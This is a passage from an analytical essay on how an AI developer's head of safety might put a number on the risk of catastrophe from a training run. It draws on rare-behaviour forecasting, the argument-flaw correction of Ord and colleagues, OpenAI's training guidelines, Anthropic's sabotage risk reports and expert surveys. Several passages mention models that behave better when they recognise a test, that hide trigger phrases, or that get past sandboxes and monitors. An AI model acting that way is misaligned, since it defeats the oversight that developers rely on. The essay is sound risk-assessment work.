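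Real requests also differ in how dangerous they are. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A developer that tests 1,000 requests is therefore likely to miss the worst of the 100,000 or more that users will send.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad that worst request will be. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even if every answer in an ordinary test would have been harmless. If the queries sent after release have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

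1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Most of the danger often comes from the few largest values, so the task is to predict those from a smaller test. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and they assume the one known as the Gumbel. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For their measure of danger, the Gumbel pattern implies that when n is large

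−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᶜ

where C and c are positive constants, which they fit to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again at 10,000 queries, to 2.67, and again at 100,000, to 1.78. Since 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ is about 0.017, the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

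Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and release size, the method's forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve, and their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold.

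The method assumes that users will send the same sort of queries as the testers did, but attackers who learn from each failure will send different ones. It also assumes that danger rises smoothly towards the worst queries, so a single secret phrase that reliably triggers dangerous behaviour would not show up in the curve.

### From one trained model to the recipe

All these tests measure what a particular trained model does. The head of safety has to decide whether to start the fifty-first run before its model exists, so the chance she wants includes the chance that training will produce a dangerous one. Her engineers can test copies saved at intervals during the run, but those results will come too late for her decision. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, its measured rate will also be too low.

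To estimate the chance that a recipe produces a dangerous model, the developer would have to repeat it with fresh seeds. More samples from one model are no substitute. If engineers train m models and draw n answers from each, the variance of their average measured rate is

B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the variance of the true rates between models and W is the average variance of single answers from the same model. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. A million answers from one model pin down that model's rate very accurately and still count as a single draw from the recipe.

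Suppose 90% of seeds lead to a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the other 10% lead to one that does so once in 1,000 times. The average rate over all seeds is about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the bad seeds. A developer that trains and tests one model has a 90% chance of reporting a rate of one in a million. If it trains ten, it still has a 35% chance of getting no bad seed, and it would have to train 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

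Nobody could afford to repeat a frontier run 29 times for this purpose, but a developer can do it with small models. If those models differ widely, the head of safety should worry that luck will also matter at full size. If they all behave alike, she gets only limited reassurance, because a mistake in the data or in the scoring of the model's work will affect every copy, whatever its seed. Small models may also be too weak to form the plans that would make a large one dangerous. Models that get almost the same scores on ordinary tests may still differ in a rare behaviour the tests don't cover.

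She can put a rough value on such an experiment. Suppose that thirty harmless small models would lower her 5% for a harmful disposition to 1% if size made no difference, and that she gives a credence of one half to their being a fair guide to the large model. If they aren't, she keeps the 5%. Her new figure is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

and the whole chain falls from 0.008% to about 0.005%.

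## Allowing for errors in the model or the safety argument

The head of safety got her figure of 0.029% from the fifty clean runs, after allowing for the possibility that the next run is different. The figure depends on assumptions and calculations that could be wrong. She may have chosen her three possible values of θ badly, her engineers may have missed an important way for a run to cause harm, or somebody may have typed a formula wrongly into a spreadsheet.

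Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that every calculated risk has this weakness. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is really the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound. (Both letters meant something else in Lewis's rule.) By the law of total probability,

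P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. The reader also thinks that a disaster would be unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, it would be about a thousand times more likely that the argument had been flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

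The correction matters mainly when the reported risk is tiny, since adding one in a million to a reported risk of 10% would make no practical difference. It also applies when a report calls a disaster impossible, because the report has shown this only if its argument is sound.

A report can allow for an error in one of its parts, as when the head of safety gave a 20% credence to the record being irrelevant. But it can't fully allow for errors in its reasoning as a whole, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

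### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, such as one asteroid approaching the Earth, and has to leave some things out. The calculation gets a number from the model. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for the asteroid but not for electrons in an atom.

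If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

This assumes that people are no more likely to slip up in the arithmetic when the theory or model is bad.

Researchers have measured error rates only for calculations, and only in other kinds of work. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, although they know that lives may depend on it. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in about 88% of them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Many of these errors would hardly change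 a conclusion, but some errors are disastrous. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

Ord and colleagues offer historical cases instead of rates for errors in models and theories. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's error came from an incomplete theory. He used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.

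Retraction rates give a rough estimate of how often papers contain any of the three kinds of error. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but the rate estimated from a statistical model was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower rate than medicine, but the head of safety has no reason to think that AI risk modelling, a young field, also has a lower rate.

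### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Critics feared that it or an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could destroy the Earth. Some worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter.

A 1999 analysis put the risk of catastrophe at a particle collider in New York below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times that limit.

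In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found what Ord and colleagues regard as a real flaw in the safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right to reject the shadow argument, the Earth's survival was good evidence of safety, and the correction may have been mistaken.

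Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the argument about black holes changed several times. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce one. Two years later, other physicists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether such radiation occurs. CERN then commissioned another analysis, which appeared in 2008 and relied partly on observations of stars. This history shows that experts could be confident of a conclusion while the reasons they gave for it kept failing, though Johnson notes that it doesn't show the collider was dangerous.

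Ord and colleagues also asked how good the safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the flaw term, P(X given not A) × P(not A), had to be below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would therefore have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a separate argument for it.

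### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced a similar decision during the Second World War. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than such a reaction could release it, and the Trinity test went ahead in 1945.

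The commentary presents this as a good example of how to treat a frightening hypothesis, because the scientists investigated it until they had enough evidence to decide. That seems fair, but their calculation gave the risk of ignition only on the assumption that their physics was right. Suppose the calculation ruled out ignition completely if it was sound, but there was a 1% chance that it was seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of ignition if it was. The risk of igniting the whole atmosphere would then have been 1 in 10,000. Castle Bravo later showed that weapons physicists could leave an important reaction out of a model.

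The success of the test is very weak evidence that the argument was sound. With the same numbers, seeing no ignition would lower the chance that the calculation was flawed only from 1% to 0.99%, because the test would probably have been safe even if the calculation was flawed.

### Correcting the developer's figure

To correct her own figure, the head of safety first needs the probability that her argument is sound. Her theory is that similar runs share a stable chance of catastrophe, so that clean runs are evidence about it. Her model includes the three values of θ and the 20% allowance for a different kind of run. Suppose, again for illustration, that she is 99% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% sure of the arithmetic:

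0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

This leaves a 5% chance of a serious flaw. She then needs the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and puts it at 2%. Her corrected credence is

0.95 × 0.029% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.13%

Nearly four-fifths of this comes from the flaw term. Even if more clean runs could reduce the 0.029% to zero, 0.1% would remain.

Both of the new inputs are open to argument, so she should show what happens when they change.

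| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.1% chance of catastrophe if flawed | 2% if flawed | 10% if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.049% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 0.033% | **0.13%** | 0.53% |
| 20% | 0.043% | 0.42% | 2.0% |

The highest figure is almost seventy times the lowest, though none of the inputs is absurd. A board that sees only the 0.13% would not know how much the figure varies with the inputs.

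She also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The 0.029% already accounts for the possibility that the record is irrelevant, so the 5% should cover only other flaws. She chose the 5% and the 2% knowing about the fifty clean runs, so she shouldn't lower them again because of those runs.

### Objections to the correction

The 2% is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that this input is usually the hardest to estimate. But leaving out the flaw term amounts to guessing that it is zero. She can also estimate the input without her model, using the count of clean runs. The uniform prior would then give 1.9%, close to her 2%, while the log-uniform prior would give 0.21% and lower her total to 0.038%.

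It may help to divide the flaws by severity. Suppose four in five flaws would leave the chance of catastrophe at about 0.03%, and the fifth would mean it is really 10%. The average is again about 2%, almost all of it from the serious flaws. A critic who thinks 2% is too high can then say whether serious flaws are rarer or less dangerous than assumed.

An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a reported risk close to zero can't fall much. Her credence would fall only from 0.029% to 0.028% if a catastrophe were impossible whenever her argument was flawed, but it would rise to about 5% if a catastrophe were certain in those cases. Ord and colleagues accept that when an argument concludes that a disaster is almost certain, doubt about the argument should usually lower the estimate.

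Ord and colleagues reject the objection that the method would forbid everything. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The head of safety can't dismiss the risk from her run this way, because her engineers can describe how it might cause a catastrophe. If she thinks cancelling the run would carry a comparable risk, she needs evidence for that too.

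The argument for the correction might be flawed. In the one-in-a-billion example, someone who was 90% sure that the argument was flawed and the reported figure should stand would still end up at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk. If the head of safety were 50% confident that she should have left the 0.029% unchanged, her figure would be about 0.078%.

### When a second argument helps

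No argument can remove the flaw term completely, but a second one can shrink it. Suppose the head of safety finds another argument that also supports 0.029%, also has a 5% chance of being flawed, and is independent of the first. The chance that both are flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If she keeps 0.029% as long as either argument is sound, and 2% if both fail, her credence becomes

0.9975 × 0.029% + 0.0025 × 2% ≈ 0.034%

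Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built their 2008 paper on black holes this way. They argued that black holes would quickly decay. If the black holes didn't decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have already produced dangerous ones. If that argument also failed, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or certain dense stars would not have survived as long as observations show they have. Ord and colleagues thought the combined argument was much stronger than any one of its parts.

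These arguments rest on different physics, but the same people made them. Mangano worked in CERN's theory division, and Giddings was expecting to take up a visiting position there. All five members of CERN's safety group came from the same division. Johnson also quotes John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on a safety report, as calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion". People who expect a particular answer may stop checking each argument for errors once it gives that answer.

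Repeated checks can all miss the same error, even when the subject is simple. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider broke apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews had also missed.

Suppose the head of safety's two arguments share an assumption that has a 3% chance of being false, and each has a further 2% chance of failing for a separate reason. Each is still about 5% likely to be flawed, but the chance that both are flawed is now 3.04%. Her credence would be about 0.089% instead of 0.034%. The shared assumption might be that the model behaves the same way during tests as it does elsewhere. If that were false, a second set of tests would add little, but a barrier that stops a model regardless of its intentions would still work.

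### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and list practices that a safety case for training should include. These cover technical safeguards, how a company manages a run, and the investigation of incidents in which a model does something its developers did not intend. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

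Some of the practices aim to make a harmful model less likely. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should track how often it recognises that it is being tested. Other practices would limit the damage if training produced a harmful model anyway. Developers should have models from the run attack their sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, and set up alerts that can pause a run automatically.

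In the formula, an automatic pause can lower the chance of catastrophe even when the argument about the model's behaviour is wrong. If better barriers reduced the head of safety's 2% for that case to 0.5%, her credence would fall from 0.13% to about 0.053%. OpenAI reported in November that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. It also reported that the Hugging Face incident had shown the danger of relying on sandboxing alone. Layers of protection are less independent if a model could get past several of them in the same way.

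IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety argument, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. If three reviewers independently had an even chance of noticing a flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. They might miss it much more often if they relied on the same test results or were all under pressure to finish the model.

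Neither news report mentions a probability of catastrophe among the things a safety case should contain, so a developer could follow every practice the reports describe without telling the reviewers how much risk remains. Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but was not sure they would be enough.

### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic has published longer arguments about the risk from its models, and it summarises them in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words in a February 2026 report. In August it raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting against what its developers intend)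 in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in numbered claims, most of them with a likelihood stated in words. The report calls it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour in general without the company knowing, and says catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is 0.4%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, twenty times lower.

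The "very unlikely" judgement rests on four claims, which concern the record of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the methods used for the current models, and tests of those models. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the claims are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they did, its evidence about both the earlier and the current models could be misleading for the same reason.

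The report also includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", which partly means that the argument has not left out an important danger. Defending this claim openly is useful, but the defence can be wrong too. The report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. As ai.rud.is points out, this made the earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk look too favourable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report argues less formally about chemical and biological weapons, and about AI that automates research, than about misalignment, so errors there may be harder for outsiders to find.

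Anthropic also asks others to check its reasoning. The pilot report came with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about a later model, relied on an unredacted copy and other material from the company. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would help in places. The August report also contains a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is not an independent judge of its own safety.

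METR's review of the misalignment section of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but this veto still makes favourable reviews weaker evidence in general, because the public might never see an unfavourable one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

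The value of a review depends on how likely it was to find a flaw. Suppose reviewers with full access would notice a serious flaw in the head of safety's argument 60% of the time, and would never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

and her credence in a catastrophe would fall from 0.13% to about 0.07%. A quick review that would catch only one flaw in five would leave it at about 0.11%. Both figures assume that the flaws the reviewers miss are no more dangerous than the ones they catch, which may be too hopeful if the worst flaws are mistakes that everyone in the field makes.

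## Drawing on expert and machine forecasts

Most of the head of safety's 0.13% comes from a guess that there is a 2% chance of catastrophe if her argument is flawed. Other people have published probabilities of AI catastrophe that she could use to check her own figure, but they were answering several different questions, none of which matches hers.

### What the published figures measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The institute also runs an automated dashboard, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026). Four leading language models answer the dashboard's questions, and the institute publishes the median.

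In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about each of 24 kinds of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a single survey question in November. Fifty-nine attendees of a meeting of AI safety leaders had answered a similar question in February.

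| Respondents | Question | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's expert panel | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four language models on its dashboard | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 272 experts | A given AI risk causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
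| 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 241 language models | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10.0%, mean 10.2% |

The question the safety leaders answered didn't mention AI, so an engineered pandemic that had nothing to do with AI would count. The leaders had also already chosen to work on such risks. Kauk's question has no deadline, so the models' answers could refer to any period.

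In the study by Saeri and colleagues, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Equating that loss with a million deaths implies $100,000 per death, whereas one of the dashboard's thresholds equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. Their categories also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so the 24 probabilities can't be added to get a total.

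The outcome a figure refers to can also change as people repeat it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But the page that introduced the dashboard cites 25% as his estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Changing only the threshold for a catastrophe can greatly change the forecast. The panel's median was 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity, but 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave the smaller event 70%, and the general public gave it 35%.

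### From a forecast for the world to a single run

None of these figures is a probability per training run. The panel's 2% covers every developer's runs until 2050, along with everything anyone does with the resulting models. To convert it, the head of safety has to assume how many of those runs carry any risk. If there are 200, and they are independent and equally risky, then each has a probability of

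1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/200) ≈ 0.0001

or about 0.01%. The 200 is only an illustration. With 20 risky runs the answer would be 0.1%, and with 2,000 it would be 0.001%.

Splitting the panel's 2% evenly across the 200 runs is also optimistic. If every catastrophe the panel has in mind is caused by at least one of those runs, their separate probabilities must add up to at least 2%, so the average must be at least 0.01%. If the runs are independent, the average is almost exactly 0.01%, but if one shared flaw would make all 200 go wrong together, each run has a probability of 2%.

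In practice, a disaster on that scale would probably stop later runs, so most of the danger would fall on the first run to expose the flaw. Suppose the whole 2% comes from the chance that a training method everyone uses will fail once models pass a certain level of ability. The first run to pass that level then has a 2% probability of catastrophe, and if it ends harmlessly, the later runs have none. In a less extreme case, ten runs at a new scale might carry nine-tenths of the risk. Each would then have a probability of about 0.18%, and each of the other 190 about 0.001%. The developer's fifty-first run is larger than any before it, so she has little reason to give it an average share of the risk.

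The panel's answers suggest one shared cause, the pace of AI progress, which affects every developer at once. The median expert gave a catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the gap is proportionally wider, at 0.08% and 1%.

Forecasts also take into account how people will respond to the danger. Some of the panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly argues that some optimistic forecasts surely assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. It is therefore circular for the head of safety to treat a low forecast as permission to start a training run, since the forecast may be low partly because the forecasters expect people in her job to stop dangerous runs.

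She can still use the published figures as a rough check. If each of 200 independent runs has a 0.13% chance of causing a catastrophe as she defines it (1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage), the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. That lies between the panel's 2% for a far larger disaster and its 62% for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The latter event has a lower threshold than hers for deaths but a higher one for damage. Any per-run figure from about 0.01% to 0.5% would also fall in that range, so the check can catch only gross errors.

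### Combining people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Suppose, for illustration, that the head of safety has two advisers who are about as far apart and give the same event 0.1% and 25%. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. She could instead take the geometric mean of their odds:

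√[(0.001/0.999) × (0.25/0.75)] ≈ 0.0183

which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. (Using odds instead of probabilities keeps the answers consistent. The geometric means of the advisers' probabilities for catastrophe and for no catastrophe are 1.6% and 86.6%, which don't add up to 100%.)

The arithmetic mean of the forecasts is right if one adviser has the correct view of the process and she thinks each is equally likely to be that adviser. The mean then follows from the law of total probability, as it did when she averaged over possible values of θ, and the high estimate again dominates the result.

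The geometric mean of odds suits a different situation, in which both advisers are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some random factor. A tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate then cancel out. But anyone confident of a very low figure has a large effect on the result. If the sceptic said one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the arithmetic mean would barely move, while the geometric result would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%. If the sceptic said zero, the geometric result would be zero. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but conceded there was a reasonable argument for simple means.

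The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both advisers learn of a warning sign that is ten times as common when a catastrophe is coming. Their figures rise to about 1% and 77%. The geometric method gives 15% whether she combines the figures before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 39% if she averages after the update and 59% if she averages before it. The 59% is right if she regards the two forecasts as rival hypotheses, because the sign also makes the worried adviser more likely to be correct. To get 59% from the updated figures, she would have to give that adviser more weight.

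The institute uses the median, which limits the influence of a few extreme answers but ignores how extreme they are. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers that Kauk uses for comparison, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A single published number omits this spread and may also omit each person's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions.

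### When several forecasts rest on the same evidence

Suppose two analysts both start at 0.1%, and each raises her figure to 1% after reading a report. If they read different reports containing independent evidence, someone who knew both should go to about 9%. If they read the same report, the figure should be 1%. Averaging their figures gives 1% either way, which ignores the second report when there is one, while multiplying the effects of the evidence gives about 9% either way, which counts a shared report twice. The head of safety therefore needs to know what her advisers have read as well as what they concluded.

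For this reason, 241 language models are much less informative than 241 independent experts. The middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, but Kauk doubts that this agreement means much, because the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities. If the errors of n forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

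n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Kauk found two patterns that simple copying doesn't obviously explain. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and models that reasoned longer gave wider ranges without much change in their best guess. More expensive models are usually more capable, but price is a crude measure of ability, and neither result shows that the models' estimates draw on any special information about their own danger.

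The dashboard's median hides how much its four models disagreed. Their probabilities for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four may have been trained on the same public arguments that informed the human panel. If she averages the panel's 2% with the dashboard's 6%, she could be counting those arguments twice, and a third time through her own estimate.

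### Asking for a forecast

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts. Forecasters must name an objective measure and a deadline, and then wait for the outcome. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the forecast is human extinction. Asking about smaller losses as well helps because people can observe them and may learn something from them about larger ones.

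The head of safety should give her advisers her definition of a catastrophe in writing, including its measure and deadline, along with the scale of the run and the precautions in place. She should ask each of them separately for a probability, and for what would change their minds, before they talk to each other. An outside expert may be good at judging evidence but hasn't seen her logs, so an answer like "0.05% if the monitoring works and 3% if it doesn't" is more useful to her than one overall figure.

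Then she can let them compare reasons. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, which used the Delphi method, experts answered anonymously over three rounds and read one another's ratings and explanations in between. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a senior colleague, and another round lets them correct answers that differed only because they had understood a definition differently. The institute's panel also gives written reasons, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them.

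The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about the same panel, needed a correction after readers found an error involving a question with a "metaprediction" framing, which asks people to predict what others will judge to be true. Someone's forecast of a group's verdict can differ a good deal from her own credence, so anyone reporting the answers has to specify which of the two they are.

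### What a good track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Testing this requires many questions whose answers are now known. The usual scores also reward accuracy. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

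Forecasting scores are very weak evidence of how well someone estimates the probability of rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares two hypothetical forecasters. One reports the true probability of every event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to reliably get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more severely, it would take about a hundred million.

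Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from experience. The number of questions required is huge partly because the comparison uses results on different questions. If both forecasters answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, and an institute could collect that many over some years.

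Someone who predicts dam failures and bank collapses well may have no skill at predicting AI catastrophes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy, a forecaster's excellent record on elections gives nobody a reason to believe her when she announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

People who forecast AI have some track record on questions about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* found that experts thought certain AI capabilities would raise a biological risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters expected those capabilities before 2030, but later tests indicated that some already existed, so the 0.3% estimate was partly out of date. This error about capabilities doesn't show that the 1.5% was right, but it is a reason not to assume that these forecasters are always alarmist.

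### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in 2026, when individual estimates were being widely reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such figures to justify public policy, but they say forecasts may help companies with private decisions. In the new introduction, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

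Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but they think human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. The second is to deduce the probability from a model of the process. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones. Nobody has comparable laws for technical progress or for a company's ability to control its models. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

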